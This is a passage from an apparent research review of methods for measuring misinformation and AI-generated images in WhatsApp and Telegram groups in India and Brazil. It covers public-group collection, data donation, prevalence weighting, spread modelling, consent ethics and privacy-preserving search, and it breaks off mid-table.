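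Micallef, Ahamad and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the practical work in *Automating Data Collection from Public WhatsApp Groups*. They followed about 1,200 groups on four phones from December 2019 to May 2021 and collected more than six million messages. WhatsApp temporarily bans accounts that join too many groups at once, so an app prompted a researcher to join a few at a time. Many groups had reached the limit, which was then 256 members, so the team had to keep trying to join them. Simões (2026) reports in *Grupos do WhatsApp já são caóticos?* that WhatsApp has raised the limit from 1,024 to 1,500 members, which should make full groups less of an obstacle.

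Staying in a group can be harder than joining, because some moderators removed members who never posted, including passive observers. The team rejoined where it could, but its records probably have more gaps for groups that remove silent members.

WhatsApp keeps received messages in a database on the phone, which researchers copy and decrypt. Photos, videos and voice notes, which a study of synthetic media needs, are separate files. Micallef and colleagues found that someone had to start each download by hand, but they still gathered 1.1 million files. Stickers matter too, as they made up about 11% of the six million messages that *A Sticker is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) collected from 1,063 Brazilian political groups during the 2022 campaign.

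Collectors used to see only the messages posted after they joined a group. Since early 2026, WhatsApp has allowed newcomers to see earlier messages, and administrators can now share a group's history even after someone has joined, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *WhatsApp ganha filtro de menções e fixação de mensagens por tempo ilimitado* (2026). This could recover the first copies of a rumour, but only where an administrator cooperates. Mixing these earlier messages with messages collected live would make some groups appear to have received rumours earlier than others.

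To remove personal data, Garimella and Tyson recorded each phone number's country, replaced the number with a code, and advised deleting the original database from the phone. They published information about the messages, such as time and format, but not the text. Researchers can still count senders by their codes, although a person with two numbers is counted twice. Faces and names inside the files have to be handled separately. A study of AI-generated content can't blur all faces at the start, because a detector may need them.

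### Matching copies and weighting the sample

Researchers match images across groups with perceptual hashes and texts with embeddings, as tipline operators do, and then decide whether to keep the copies. Dos Santos, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*, found 84,640 messages about vaccines in Brazilian public groups and dropped 5.18% as near-duplicates. Dropping copies makes sense when studying which claims exist, but estimating exposure requires keeping them, since a claim posted in 50 groups reaches more people than a claim posted in one.

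Experts can label only a small part of a large collection, and researchers often give them extra popular items because those matter most. Weighting corrects for this by dividing each labelled item by its probability of selection:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, y_i / \pi_i}{\sum_i s_i / \pi_i}$$

The sums run over the labelled images. $y_i$ is 1 if image $i$ is false and 0 otherwise, $s_i$ is the number of times members shared it, and $\pi_i$ is its probability of selection. The result is the share of all postings that carry a false image. Setting every $s_i$ to 1 gives the share of distinct images that are false.

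Suppose a collection holds 100 popular images with 100 shares each and 9,900 others with two shares each. Experts label all the popular images and one in 100 of the others, and find that 30 of the popular images and nine of the 99 others are false. In the labelled sample, 39 of 199 images are false, or 19.6%. Weighting for the different sampling rates gives an estimate of 9.3% of distinct images and 16.1% of shares. Weighting cannot correct for messaging groups that the researchers never found, because nobody knows how likely those groups were to be selected.

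### False images before India's 2019 election

The best-known prevalence estimate from public groups comes from *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (Garimella and Eckles, 2020). The researchers joined more than 5,000 Indian political groups and collected over five million messages, including 1.6 million images, from October 2018 to June 2019. Three journalists with fact-checking experience labelled 2,500 of the images, 500 drawn at random and the 2,000 most shared. The journalists could see the surrounding chat and search the web for earlier uses of each image.

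The headline estimate is that about 13% of shared images were known misinformation. The journalists found 10% obviously false, and fact-checkers had already debunked another 3%. The detailed weighted estimates for shares are slightly higher, at 11.1% and 3.2%, but the difference is well within sampling error. The journalists could not settle 42% of image shares without a proper fact-check, which is a much larger source of uncertainty and makes the 13% closer to a minimum. About a quarter of the shares they could settle were false.

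Old pictures presented out of context made up 34% of the false images, memes with invented quotes or statistics 30%, and simple doctored photographs 10%. People could make all three without generative AI, so the study is a useful baseline. If someone repeated it today with the same search terms and labelling rules, and synthetic images had risen while these older types had fallen, that would suggest AI was partly replacing cheapfakes and not just adding to them.

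Garimella and Eckles also trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to recognise misinformation. They balanced the two classes, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model based on image content scored over 0.95 at distinguishing false images from randomly chosen ones, but only 0.78 at distinguishing them from images that the journalists had cleared. The accuracy of content-based models fell as low as 0.55 when the training and test images came from different periods.

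The models had probably learned the topics of false images at the time. Misinformation peaked around protests in December, a terrorist attack in Kashmir in February, clashes with Pakistan soon afterwards and the election in April. Learning to recognise old war photographs does little to help a model detect a fake opinion poll. Models that used only metadata, such as which users and groups had shared an image, had lower scores at first, but their scores fell much less across periods.

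Part of this material is open to other researchers. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp*, released false images from two elections, with a coded group, a coded user and a time for every share:

| | Brazil, 2018 | India, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Political groups monitored | over 400 | over 5,000 |
| Different false images | 135 | 897 |
| Times shared | 2,209 | 57,766 |
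| Groups in which they appeared | 184 | 2,662 |

The average false image was shared 16 times in the Brazilian set and 64 times in the Indian one. This doesn't show that false images spread more widely in India, because Reis and colleagues monitored far more groups there. Journalists also labelled images only in India, and most of the images they saw had been selected because they were popular. The researchers say they can't estimate how many false images they missed.

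### Current monitoring in Brazil

Telegram is easier to monitor than WhatsApp because its official interface lets software read public groups and channels. Ipea, a Brazilian government research institute, and the Federal University of Bahia (UFBA) use this interface to follow the far right. *Narrativas desinformativas sobre políticas públicas no Telegram* (Brito and Nascimento, 2026) analyses 652,388 messages from 1,512 channels and 567 groups, dated March 2022 to March 2026. These messages, about 1% of a collection of 57.2 million, matched a list of keywords on 24 areas of public policy. The list includes slang, such as "picada" (sting) for a vaccine.

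A keyword match shows only that somebody in a far-right chat mentioned a policy, not that the message was false, so 652,388 is not a count of disinformation. Brito and Nascimento themselves recommend reading keyword counts as orders of magnitude.

Brito and Nascimento's monthly averages come from overlapping periods. Separating the periods gives about 14,900 matching messages a month in the first two years, 13,000 in the next 18 months and 10,100 in the last six. The number of chats with a match also drops, from 2,079 over the four years to 842 in the last six months. They suggest that activity has concentrated in fewer chats, that some chats have closed or moved elsewhere, or that members have changed their vocabulary. Part of the drop in chats is due to the shorter period, because four years will catch more occasionally active chats than six months even if nothing changes.

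The Brazilian company Palver reports mentions per 100,000 messages in the groups it monitors. Its report on the former president's house arrest, *Bolsonaro* (Papa, 2025), gives peaks of 892 on WhatsApp and 578 on Telegram. The WhatsApp peak came on 5 August 2025, the day after the order.

A rate like this doesn't rise merely because the company adds groups or people chat more. It is useful for following one topic over time, as long as the groups and search terms stay the same. But it also depends on how much people talk about other things. If 5,000 of a day's million messages mention the arrest, the rate is 500 per 100,000 messages. If there is no football the next day and the total halves, another 5,000 mentions give a rate of 1,000, even though people are talking about the arrest no more than before.

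Peak rates also depend on the period measured. A second Palver report, by Zaine (2025), gives a peak of about 2,000 per 100,000 during Bolsonaro's trial, but that figure covers a single hour, 5 p.m. on 2 September. The busiest hour nearly always exceeds the average for its day, so this doesn't mean that the trial attracted twice as much attention as the arrest.

The rate also doesn't measure how many people wrote or saw the messages, or what they thought. Papa separates frequently forwarded messages from replies, which gives some idea of what they thought. Only 3% of the forwarded messages supported the arrest, compared with 11% of the replies, so viral content was more one-sided than the conversation around it.

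Mention rates don't measure votes. In October 2026, Palver's co-founder credited a digital strategy on a pro-Lula WhatsApp channel with winning votes and turning the race around, as Shores (2026) reports in *A decisão de Janones no canal 'Exército do Lula'*. That may be true, but showing it would require evidence about voters, such as an experiment or repeated interviews with the same people.

### Reconstructing how an item spread

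With time-stamped copies of an item from several groups, a researcher can see where it appeared first, how quickly it reached other groups and how many people posted it. Group memberships provide clues about its route. Suppose a generated image appears in group A at 9:00, in group B at 9:40 and in group C at 14:00. The person who posted it in B also belongs to A, so it may well have travelled from A to B. Nobody in C belongs to A or B, so the image must have reached C by a route the researcher can't see.

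When the same image appears in group A and then in group B, researchers can only guess that it spread from A to B. Perceptual hashes show that the two pictures match, but they would also match if the person who posted in B had received the image from a cousin, or if two people had separately saved it from a website.

The image also may not have started in Group A, since the 2019 tipline comparison suggested that popular images often pass through private chats first. Researchers can partly check this with the forwarding label. If the first copy in A already has the double arrow, the image had been forwarded several times before it reached A. A missing label doesn't rule this out, because many viral copies lack one.

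Researchers who can't see private chats tend to count too few copies of a message, date its first appearance too late and count too many independent sources. Two branches of one chain look unrelated when the chat connecting them is missing from the data. For the harm estimate, the reconstructed spread therefore gives a minimum for the number of groups reached and only a rough idea of how fast it happened.

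Researchers can still use timing to answer narrower questions. *Misinformation Campaigns* notes that fact-checkers had debunked most of the messages in its monitored groups before members shared them. Slow fact-checking therefore can't have been the main problem there.

### How public groups differ from ordinary ones

Public groups tend to be large. The ones that Garimella and Tyson joined had a median of 127 members when the limit was 256. Private groups may be closer to that size than one would expect, since *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) found a median of 104 members among groups that users in Uttar Pradesh donated. But that study accepted only active groups with more than five members, which excluded the smallest family chats.

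The difference in subject matter is probably greater. About half of Brazilian users avoid talking about politics in the family group to prevent arguments, according to a survey in Correio Braziliense (2025). Members of a public group that researchers found by searching for a party's name don't have that reason to avoid politics. Participation is also uneven, with 1% of users sending 37% of the messages in Garimella and Tyson's data.

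The partisan balance of a sample depends on which parties advertise their groups. In Garimella and Eckles's sample, 24.4% of the groups belonged to India's ruling BJP or to religious groups that supported it, and only 5% to the opposition Congress. False images made up 8% of the total in BJP groups and 3% in Congress groups. Both figures are below the overall 13%, so they must have been calculated differently, and only the contrast between them is informative. A sample with more Congress groups would probably have given a lower overall estimate.

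The people who run these groups may also know that researchers are watching. Brazilian journalists began using a WhatsApp monitor from the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) in 2018, and by 2022 it covered more than 1,000 public groups, according to UFMG's *Mensagens sobre Crime Organizado no WhatsApp* (2022). Far-right chats in Brazil write "$TF" for the STF, the supreme court, partly to escape keyword searches. Operators can also avoid attention by moving their most extreme material to closed groups, and Garimella and Eckles acknowledge that they may have missed such content.

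Public political groups probably contain more AI-generated campaign videos and satire than a family chat, and fewer cloned voices of relatives asking for money. Using the share of AI-generated content in public groups to estimate the share in private ones could therefore overstate political persuasion and understate fraud.

### Observing without consent

Researchers disagree about whether they may record these groups without asking. The Carter Center's draft *Considerations for Closed Messaging Research in Democratic Contexts* (2020) distinguishes four approaches: relying on voluntary contributions such as tips, entering a group by invitation or with consent, entering public groups as an identified researcher who leaves on request, and entering without identifying oneself. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers in some studies of India's 2019 election identified themselves,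 while those from several academic organisations in Brazil did not.

Defenders of silent observation note that anyone can join these groups through an open link. Garimella and Tyson argue that members know strangers will read their messages, and that WhatsApp's terms warn that other members can save and pass them on. Micallef and colleagues obtained a waiver of consent on the grounds that asking everyone would have been impracticable and would have affected the findings. Announcing a researcher may also discourage people from talking freely, as even critics of silent observation acknowledge. Without this research, the public would know much less about what campaigns send to thousands of people at a time.

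Critics reply that a link doesn't make a conversation public. *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024) points out that the messages are still encrypted and that researchers have to join to read them. Tattle's *Responsible Data Collection and Sharing from Closed Messaging Apps* (2021) warns against treating groups as public by default, because members sign up with phone numbers that can identify them. British guidance in UKRI's *Internet mediated research* treats "intentionally public" online spaces as in the public domain, but a link posted online doesn't show that the whole group intended to be public. Any member who has the link can post it, and the others may never find out.

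Observation seems easiest to justify in large groups that a party advertises to recruit strangers, and hardest in a neighbourhood group whose link somebody posted on Facebook. Counting copies of a viral video is also easier to justify than quoting what a member wrote about it.

Many teams compromise. Garimella and Eckles, for example, had a waiver from their university's ethics board and stated on their WhatsApp profile that they were collecting data for research. This is honest, but few members of a busy group are likely to look at the profile. Posting a notice in the chat reaches more people but misses those who join later, and researchers have not agreed on how long to wait for objections before starting. *Do Not Harm in Private Chat App* argues for treating consent as a continuing conversation with the people being studied, which is feasible for an ethnographer in three groups but hard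 to imagine for a team collecting messages from 5,000.

The usual safeguards limit the damage if data leaks. Micallef and colleagues kept the decrypted messages on one encrypted computer and restricted access even within their own team. Brito and Nascimento, whose collecting accounts do not post, identify no individual users. These measures protect members' identities but give members no say in whether researchers record their messages. *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application* therefore proposes involving users directly in collecting their chats.

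## Collecting messages from private groups by data donation

Data donation, in which users give researchers a copy of messages from their own phones, reaches family, neighbourhood and caste groups that never post an invitation link. It also shows which donors' phones received an item, so researchers can estimate the share of people who received it as well as its share of messages.

An early version of data donation relied on group administrators. Chauchard and Garimella (2022), in *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India?*, asked 1,547 local party workers in Uttar Pradesh to add the research team to the main WhatsApp group they ran for their party. Of these, 52% agreed and 34% provided a usable group, 533 in all. Coders labelled about 40,000 images from nine months of chat, and misinformation and hateful content made up only a few percent. That is well below the 13% that Garimella and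 Eckles estimated for India's public political groups, though the two studies selected groups and labelled images differently.

### From a doorstep visit to a stored message

Most later studies use a tool that Garimella and Chauchard developed in India and Brazil and describe in *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024). A field worker from a survey firm visits a potential donor with a flyer that explains the project, the removal of personal details and how to withdraw. If the person agrees, they open WhatsApp's "linked devices" menu, normally used to connect a computer, and scan a QR code on the field worker's tablet. The field worker never handles the donor's phone. People can also donate remotely, but this requires a second screen, which many lack, and early tests suggested that people trust a visitor more.

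The tablet then lists the donor's groups. The tool has already ticked those with more than four members and at least 15 messages in the past two weeks, and the donor can untick any of them. Nobody can add a smaller group or a one-to-one chat. Garimella and Chauchard chose the minimum size to exclude groups made up of a couple and their two children, and later studies raised it to six members.

Donors choose whether to give the past two months of messages, the next two months, or both. For future messages, the tool stays linked to the account and copies new material every night for two months, then disconnects. The field worker also asks about the donor's background and about up to five of the groups, including ones the donor withheld. Donors receive payment, usually phone credit, within a few weeks.

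Before storing a text, the software sends it through a Google service that replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with random codes. The researchers later delete the key that could reverse the codes. For images and videos, the software computes a hash to find copies, then blurs faces and number plates, then deletes the originals. Items found in at least five groups, about 1% of the content, can stay unblurred if the core team sees nothing personal in them. The files travel encrypted to a server that only the lead researchers and their core team can access.

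Staff are then supposed to check for identifying details the software missed, such as a shop sign or a tattoo. As of November 2024, the team had not yet done this at scale.

Blurring faces makes AI-generated content harder to study, because face-swap detectors need an unblurred face. Hashes taken before blurring should still let researchers find copies of a known fake, but they would probably miss a new one that reached only two or three groups. Running the detector before blurring would avoid this. Voice notes are even harder to anonymise, because disguising a voice would destroy the traces that show it was cloned.

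### How harmful items spread in Uttar Pradesh

*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* analyses over five million messages from 5,953 groups. About 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh donated the messages between October 2023 and June 2024. The team chose ten districts at random and ten villages in each, then recruited donors until the sample matched the census for age, caste and religion, but set no quota for gender. Researchers have also searched the donated images for AI-generated ones.

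A professional fact-checker labelled 2,019 items from the last three months of 2023 that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times. These included 401 items of misinformation, 111 of hate speech and 116 of political propaganda.

The researchers could see when an item first appeared in a group but not where it had come from, so they had to infer its route. They assumed that a group was more likely to have received the item from a group that had it minutes earlier than from one that had it days earlier. They then fitted a tree in which each group passes the item to $b$ other groups, for $h$ rounds. Because they estimated that they could see only about 2% of all groups, they looked for the values of $b$ and $h$ that would produce the observed fragments if the other 98% were missing. The full tree contains

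$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^h = \frac{b^{h+1} - 1}{b - 1}$$

groups. Applying this formula to the study's average values shows how small differences in $b$ and $h$ compound:

| Type of item | $b$ | $h$ | Groups reached, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 | 990 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 | 910 |
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | 770 |
| Other items forwarded many times | 3.47 | 4.77 | 530 |
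| Unlabelled items | 2.85 | 4.50 | 170 |

After adding data on group sizes, the researchers estimate that harmful items reach about five times as many people as normal messages, and nearly twice as many as other viral items. The second comparison is fairer, because the fact-checker labelled only items that were already viral.

Format explains little of the difference in $b$, even though nearly 90% of the hate speech and propaganda was video. In a regression that also controlled for how often an item had been forwarded, misinformation had a $b$ about 0.33 higher than normal content, while video added only 0.04.

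The study found no type of person who was especially good at starting a chain. Average $b$ varied only between 2.73 and 2.84 across categories of age, caste, religion, income and education. This is weak evidence because, if only 2% of groups are visible, the first person seen posting an item will rarely be the one who started it. The comparison also covers messages of every kind, so it can't show who spreads harmful ones.

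The 2% figure is a rough assumption. The researchers tried rates from 1% to 5%, and harmful items spread furthest at every rate. But absolute reach depends heavily on the rate. By the formula above, the average hateful item reaches about 1,860 groups at 1% and 360 at 5%, though in both cases that is about 1.7 times the average for other viral items. The study is therefore much better evidence about relative spread than about $N$, the number of people exposed. In simulations, the method also overestimated the depth of short chains by 17% to 25%, and the real chains seem to be short.

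The model also assumes that every group is equally likely to be in the sample, but larger groups are more likely to contain a donor. If 1% of people donate, independently of each other, a group of ten has a 9.6% chance of containing a donor and a group of 200 has an 87% chance. Researchers know the size of each donated group, so they could reduce this bias by giving small groups more weight.

### Images, videos and the limits of automatic labels

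A second Uttar Pradesh collection covers India's 2024 general election. *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, by Nemani and Garimella, analyzes messages that 3,127 people donated from 4,818 groups, dating from April to September 2024. An AI model described each image and video in words, and a language model then sorted all the messages into 14 topics. Politics accounted for 16% of the content, although only about 10% of the groups were explicitly political.

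About 65% of the political content was images or video, so a text-only study would have missed most of it. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Nemani and Garimella analysed every viral message (one marked as forwarded many times) but only 5% of the rest. This made viral messages about a fifth of their sample instead of 1%. About 10% of political videos were viral, compared with 1% of political texts, so the sample contains too many videos unless the researchers weighted the results to correct for this.

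The same sampling affects their comparison with television. They matched WhatsApp messages to headlines from five prime-time news anchors and found 2,884 matches, 62% of them images or video. On average, 28% of the messages on a matched topic were viral, which they compare with 1% in the whole collection. Most of that gap probably comes from the sampling, because about 20% of all the messages they searched were viral.

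Nemani and Garimella also tested whether AI models could replace human coders. They recruited 40 people from the places where donors lived, and at least three of them judged each of 16,379 messages. On the F1 scale, the models scored 0.67 for recognising political content, but only 0.29 for hateful content, 0.26 for misleading claims and 0.16 for content about caste. Rebalancing the rare categories raised the last three scores to 0.60, 0.54 and 0.33. The study used models available in October 2025, and current ones may well do better. But the human coders often disagreed with each other, and sometimes treated as ordinary what the researchers considered plainly hateful, which would still be a problem with newer models.

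Models also labelled viral messages more accurately than other messages, so a team that tests its classifier only on viral ones will overestimate how well it works on an ordinary family chat.

### Studying only what has gone viral

Another way to limit the work, and the intrusion, is to keep only items marked as forwarded many times. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, collected 1,391 such items in three countries, and local experts checked them:

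| | India | Indonesia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 31 men in one village | 74 university students | 75 people, mostly from a university's list of research volunteers |
| Groups | 164 | 97 | 140 |
| Viral items | 604 | 177 | 610 |
| Share that was misinformation | 26% | 30.5% | 10.5% |
| Misinformation that fact-checkers had already debunked | 60 of 158 | 17 of 53 | 20 of 64 |

Nearly half of the misinformation was video. Much of the Indian material attacked Muslims, whereas health advice was prominent in Indonesia and politics in Colombia. Group members almost never corrected a false item, and no fact-checks circulated among the viral messages. People in such groups will usually see a fake without any rebuttal, so an experiment on persuasion should present it that way.

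These percentages apply to a very small share of the messages people receive. In the WhatsApp Explorer pilots in India and Brazil, only about 1% of messages carried the mark. If the same was true in the Indian village, viral misinformation made up about 0.3% of all messages there, and the study does not cover the other 99%. A fake aimed at one neighbourhood may never be forwarded often enough to get the mark, and many copies of viral messages lose it.

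Caste-based and Hindu nationalist groups made up 13% of the Indian groups but supplied 40% of the viral messages. In a sample of 31 donors, including one or two more members of such groups could noticeably change the result.

### Who refuses and what donors withhold

Most people decline to donate. Garimella and Chauchard first tried random sampling in one district of Uttar Pradesh in August 2023. They planned to approach 800 people but stopped after six days because fewer than 15% had donated, despite fairly large payments. More than half of those approached could not have donated because they had no smartphone, no mobile data or hardly any WhatsApp activity, so the rate among those who could was at least twice as high.

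Brazilians seemed more willing to donate. When Garimella and Chauchard asked people whether they would, 25% of 426 in the city of Blumenau and 18% of 999 in the state of Pernambuco said yes. Among eligible WhatsApp users in Pernambuco, 35% said yes. Fewer people would probably have donated than said they would.

The team then switched to quota sampling through local recruiters. In one Indian district, it asked 35 recruiters to each find about ten donors near their homes, with set numbers from different demographic groups. The recruiters brought in 379 donors and 1,094 messaging groups at a fraction of the cost of random sampling, but nobody recorded how many people declined to donate.

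Quotas can make donors resemble the population in age or caste, but they don't remove other differences between people who would donate and people who wouldn't. Suppose 30% of a village would donate, and 10% of those people have received a certain AI fake, compared with 20% of everyone else. The true figure for the village is 17%, but the study would report 10% even if it filled every quota.

The best check on whether refusals bias the sample comes from the earlier study of party workers, because Chauchard and Garimella had already interviewed everyone they asked for access. The workers whose groups they obtained were somewhat younger and less experienced than the rest, but no less likely to belong to the ruling party or its hard-line affiliates. This makes a large political bias less likely, though the other workers may still have run different kinds of group.

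People who agree to donate share most of their eligible groups. In the pilot, the average Indian donor gave 2.53 of 2.92 eligible groups, and the average Brazilian donor gave 3.38 of 4.39. Dividing the total number of donated groups by the number of donors gives slightly higher averages, so donors may have withheld even less. Garimella and Chauchard take this as a sign that the choice of groups caused little bias. But the averages don't show which groups donors unticked, and someone who withholds only one may well choose the most extreme. Comparing donors' descriptions of donated and withheld groups would help show whether their choices caused bias.

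The eligibility rules exclude far more chats than the donors do. The average Indian donor belonged to 14.6 groups, about 80% of which were too small or too quiet to qualify. The tool also leaves out all one-to-one chats, of which donors had an average of 140 in India and 171 in Brazil. A cloned voice of a relative asking for money would normally arrive in a one-to-one chat. Researchers can therefore learn a lot from a donation study about political videos in large groups, but almost nothing about this kind of fraud.

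The most obvious gap in the Indian data is the shortage of women donors. The large Uttar Pradesh collection had no gender quota, and all 31 donors in the village studied by Garimella and colleagues were Hindu men, although many Muslims live there. In the random-sampling pilot, young men were among the groups that donated at almost three times the overall rate. Data donation can reach women, who made up 78% of the Indonesian donors and 60% of the Colombian ones. Male donors supply messages that women post in mixed groups, but they can't supply messages from women-only groups, and their phones don't show what the average woman receives.

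A representative sample of donors can still produce an unrepresentative set of messages, because some donors give more groups than others. In the Indian pilot, upper-caste donors gave 4.8 groups on average and Dalit donors 1.9, while Hindus gave 3.2 and Muslims 1.2. A simple count of messages therefore gives upper-caste Hindus extra weight. Researchers can avoid this by calculating exposure for each donor first and then averaging over donors.

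### Members who never agreed

A person who consents to donate a group's messages also exposes everyone else in the group. Half of the 5,953 groups in the large Uttar Pradesh collection had at least 104 members. Those groups alone account for about 310,000 memberships, compared with 3,500 donors. Some people belong to several of the groups, but those who never agreed still far outnumber those who did.

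Garimella and Chauchard accept that a donor can't consent for others. They argue that asking every member would be impractical and could spoil the research, so credible anonymisation has to replace consent. The minimum group size and the limited time window also reduce the intrusion. Garimella and colleagues add that an item forwarded many times has already reached a wide audience, so keeping only such items exposes little private information.

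Chauchard and Garimella argued in 2022 that Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows data to be processed without consent for research in the public interest. A data compliance officer at Leiden University reviewed the project on this point. But Article 6 isn't sufficient on its own for messages that reveal political opinions or religion, which Article 9 protects separately, with its own conditions for research.

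Xiao and colleagues compare a donor to a journalist's source who reports what other people said. Any recipient of an encrypted message is free to show it to someone else, and a dataset limited to the donors' own messages would be nearly useless. But they object to how WhatsApp Explorer stores messages, which remain readable on a central server where a leak or a court order could expose them. Its software looks for patterns such as phone numbers, but plenty of identifying information has no pattern. For example, "The headmaster's son has left his wife" identifies the man to everyone in the village without containing a name or number.

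Garimella and Chauchard concede that their anonymisation isn't foolproof, which is why they also rely on the public-interest argument. Another problem is that, besides the chosen groups, the tool collects the donor's contact list and the identities of people the donor has written to, in coded form. Researchers may also have to report evidence of a serious crime to the authorities, after consulting an ethics board. Donors have read about the project, been paid and can withdraw, but the other group members have had none of this and may never learn that the study exists.

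### Counting messages without reading them

Synopsis, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, tries to reduce the risk to all members by never letting the researcher see a message. It works as follows:

1. The donor's software converts each message into an embedding and compresses it to about 500 numbers. It also makes a second copy with random noise added.
2. The software splits both copies into pieces and sends them to different servers. No server can reconstruct a message from its own pieces. This matters because an attacker can often recover the original text from an ordinary embedding.
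3. A researcher types an example of the message to look for, sets how similar a match must be, and chooses the days to search.
4. The servers jointly compare the query with every stored message, without reassembling any of them, and count the matches for each day.
5. The researcher receives only the daily counts, or a yes or no to whether each count passed a threshold.

Counts alone could still give someone away. If a count rose from 0 to 1 when a particular person's message arrived, the researcher would know what that person had written. Synopsis therefore uses differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to make the answer nearly the same whether or not any one message is in the data. Formally, for two datasets $X$ and $Y$ that differ in one message, and any set of answers $S$,

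$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(Y) \in S] + \delta$$

where $M$ is the system and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy and a lot of noise. Every query on the same day's messages can reveal a little more, so each day has a fixed privacy budget. Researchers can save it by using the noisy copy first:

| | Exact copy | Noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
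| Daily count | Accurate to within a few messages; uses budget every time | Often far too high; free |
| Above a threshold? | Accurate; uses budget only when the answer is yes | Many false alarms; free |

When the budget for a day runs out, the servers delete the exact copy and keep only the noisy one.

In a test on 3,442 Hindi messages with 75 true matches over 26 days, the exact copy gave an average daily error of 0.6 messages at $\varepsilon = 1$. The noisy copy had an error of 39, more than ten times the true daily average of about three, and raised a false alarm on 7 of 24 days. It overcounts mainly because many messages fall just outside the range of a match, and noise pushes more messages into that range than out of it. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 4 cut the noisy copy's error to 2.2, but one message could then make some answers about 55 times more likely ($e^4 \approx 55$), which is weak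 protection.

Even so, the two copies worked well together. Xiao and colleagues used the noisy copy to find a rise in talk about the Ram temple in Ayodhya in the second half of January 2024, then used the exact copy to identify 22 January, the day the temple was inaugurated. Searching the full test set of 34,024 messages took about 30 seconds. Search time grows in proportion to the number of messages, so one query on the five million from Uttar Pradesh would take about an hour and a quarter.

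All of these test messages came from 12 public groups, so the system's performance on private groups is still unknown. The guarantee also applies to each message, not each person, so someone who posts the same thing hundreds of times gets less protection than an occasional sender. This was deliberate, because journalists often want to find repeat posters.

The biggest drawback of Synopsis for research on AI-generated persuasion is that it keeps no files, so a researcher can't run a detector on a voice note, read an unfamiliar rumour or have a fact-checker label a sample. Somebody has to discover the item first, for instance through a tipline, and researchers can then use Synopsis to see when people began sending similar text. The count of similar messages will probably include some that mock or debunk the claim, because these can be close to it in meaning.

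## Finding the AI-generated share of a sample

Researchers with a collection of messages need to know how many of the items are AI-generated and how many of those mislead. One number can't substitute for the other, because much AI content is harmless or openly artificial, like the approved portrayals and soft fakes that Daepp and colleagues catalogued in India, and many misleading pictures are cheapfakes, which are made without AI.

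The best estimate for private groups covers images in Uttar Pradesh around India's 2024 general election. Chauchard and Garimella (2026) found in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* that 0.7% of the images were AI-generated, and estimated the true share at about 1.1% after allowing for those they had missed. The images date from March to July 2024, before today's image and video generators were released, and the estimate does not cover video or voice notes.

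### Deciding what counts

Before counting AI-generated pictures, researchers have to decide how much AI editing makes a picture AI-generated. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five commercial detectors on 15 press photos from the US-Iran war. They also used AI to make a light and a heavy edit of each photo. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the heavy edit changed the photo's meaning, for example by making a ship sink.

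The detectors flagged between 27% and 93% of the lightly edited photos. If a tenth of a sample had been retouched like this, the choice of detector alone could change the estimated prevalence by 6.6 percentage points, six times the Uttar Pradesh estimate. It therefore seems best to keep separate counts of wholly generated images, real photos whose meaning was altered with AI, and cosmetic edits.

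Whether an item misleads is a separate judgement that often depends on the caption and the surrounding chat. For example, a generated picture of a railway station misleads only if it is presented as news rather than fantasy. People disagree a lot about such cases. Nemani and Garimella let their annotators scroll through the chat around each message, but agreement was only 0.3 to 0.5 for most categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number of misleading items will therefore usually be less certain than the number of AI-generated ones.

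### Searching in stages

When about one image in 100 is AI-generated, a person would have to look at 100,000 images to find 1,000 of them. Researchers can save most of this work by letting software discard the obvious negatives. Chauchard and Garimella started with 2.1 million images, which 3,547 people had donated from about 6,500 groups, and drew a random 10%. They then worked in stages:

1. **A cheap model screens every sampled image.** They used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that researchers can run on their own computers, so most donated images never have to go to an outside company. Any AI image that this model passes as real drops out of the count, so it should flag generously.
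2. **A stronger model checks the flagged images.** They used OpenAI's GPT-4o. This stage removes false alarms but also rejects some real finds.
3. **Experts review what is left.** They looked at 3,158 images. Experts can also be wrong in both directions, and they have most trouble with the most realistic pictures.
4. **Reviewers audit a random sample of the discarded images.** The audit shows roughly how many AI images the first stage missed. A small audit leaves a wide margin of error, and the auditors will overlook some AI images too.

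An AI image is counted only if it passes all of the first three stages, so overall recall is the product of their recalls. If the stages keep 80%, 90% and 90% of the AI images that reach them, overall recall is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65.

Chauchard and Garimella tested the first stage's recall using the audit and a separate benchmark of AI and real images. Their correction doesn't add back AI images that GPT-4o or the experts wrongly rejected, which is one reason to treat 1.1% as a lower bound.

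The sample was a tenth of the collection, or about 210,000 images, and the 3,158 that reached the experts were 1.5% of it. The experts confirmed roughly half of those, so relying on the two models alone would have about doubled the count of AI images.

### Correcting for misses and false alarms

The correction needs three quantities. Let $q$ be the share of the sample that the procedure flags, $P$ its precision (the share of flagged items that really are AI-generated) and $R$ its recall. The correctly flagged items make up $q \times P$ of the sample. They also make up the true prevalence times $R$. Setting the two equal gives the estimated prevalence:

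$$\hat{p} = \frac{q \times P}{R}$$

If the experts' verdicts contain no false positives, $P$ is 1 and the 0.7% only has to be divided by recall. On the benchmark, the first stage's recall ranged from 0.98 for images from the generator Stable Diffusion XL to 0.49 for images from FLUX.1:

| If all the AI images were as easy to find as those from… | Recall | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|
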